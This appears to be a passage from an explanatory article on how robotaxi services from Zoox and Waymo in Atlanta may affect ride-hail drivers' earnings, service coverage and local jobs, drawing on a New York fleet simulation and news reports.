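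A platform that always favours robotaxis can hurt itself. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, who simulated a mixed fleet using 1.1 million midday trips in New York from January 2020. (Gao works for Amazon, Zoox's owner.) As robotaxis took more rides, drivers earned less, and some quit before there were enough new robotaxis to replace them. When too many customers could not get a car, the simulated platform started favouring drivers again until it had enough robotaxis to do without them.

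In a model of two midday hours in New York, 93 per cent of people who asked for a ride got one when there were 13,000 drivers and no robotaxis, compared with 84 per cent when there were 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers. Service fell by about 5 per cent in Times Square and 13 per cent in Stapleton, on Staten Island, and the average wait in some outlying areas rose by 20 minutes. These figures don't carry over to Atlanta, because the model covers only two hours in one very dense city, but service could decline there in the same way. A driver who relies on short trips around Midtown may stop working if robotaxis take them, leaving nobody to pick up a passenger in a suburb that no robotaxi serves.

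Researchers have not settled how robotaxis affect drivers. In another study mentioned in the same article, robotaxis did not harm drivers and might even have helped them, depending on how the platform divided up the rides. Dividing rides in a way that protects drivers will soon be harder in Atlanta, because Uber can divide up only the rides booked through Uber. Waymo's own app is due there in 2028, and Zoox expects to use its own app from the start.

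### The jobs a robotaxi service creates

Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes research suggesting that robotaxis redistribute work among different roles. Not all of it will be in the city where the vehicles drive:

| Work | Where it has to be | What is known about Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Remote guidance | Anywhere in the United States | Several centres, with staff numbers and pay apparently unpublished |
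| Recovering stuck vehicles | Near the operating area | Zoox sends its own field crews |
| Cleaning, charging and maintenance | At a local depot | Zoox runs its own depots |
| Building vehicles | At the factory | Hayward, California |

Carscoops reported that a federal rule requires remote operators to be based in the United States, but the rule does not bring any of those jobs to Atlanta. The factory jobs are in California. The only jobs Atlanta can count on are those on the crews and at the depot, and Zoox does not appear to have said how many people it employs there or what they earn.

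Waymo has promised to open two service centres in Washington, D.C., and hire hundreds of people there if the city lets it operate, according to Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026). Waymo representative Matthew Walsh acknowledged that drivers would lose jobs but expected more work for fleet managers and parts suppliers, saying the company goes through "an incredible amount of tires."

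If "hundreds" means 300 full-time jobs, that is 12,000 hours of work a week. A robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day replaces up to 112 hours of driving a week, so those jobs would offset the work lost to about 107 robotaxis. If the same 300 people could look after 500 vehicles, the city would lose far more hours of work than it gained. A robotaxi company also has to use fewer hours of labour per ride than a driver does, or it will struggle to save money by removing the driver. Uber says in its policy paper that the new jobs are unlikely to absorb most of the affected drivers, though that conclusion also helps it argue for laws that require human drivers.

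Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymos, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). For someone who drove full time, a depot job with regular wages might be an improvement. It is less useful to a parent who drives ten hours a week while the children are at school, because a depot needs people on fixed shifts, and much of the cleaning and charging is likely to happen at night, when demand is low.

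Drivers also do things that depot workers can't take over. Leah Kaplan, a George Washington University researcher who worked on a study of this, said in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". In Uber's paper, one example is helping passengers with folding wheelchairs, who often rely on the driver. Those passengers will still need a car with a driver unless Zoox sends someone to the kerb to help them.
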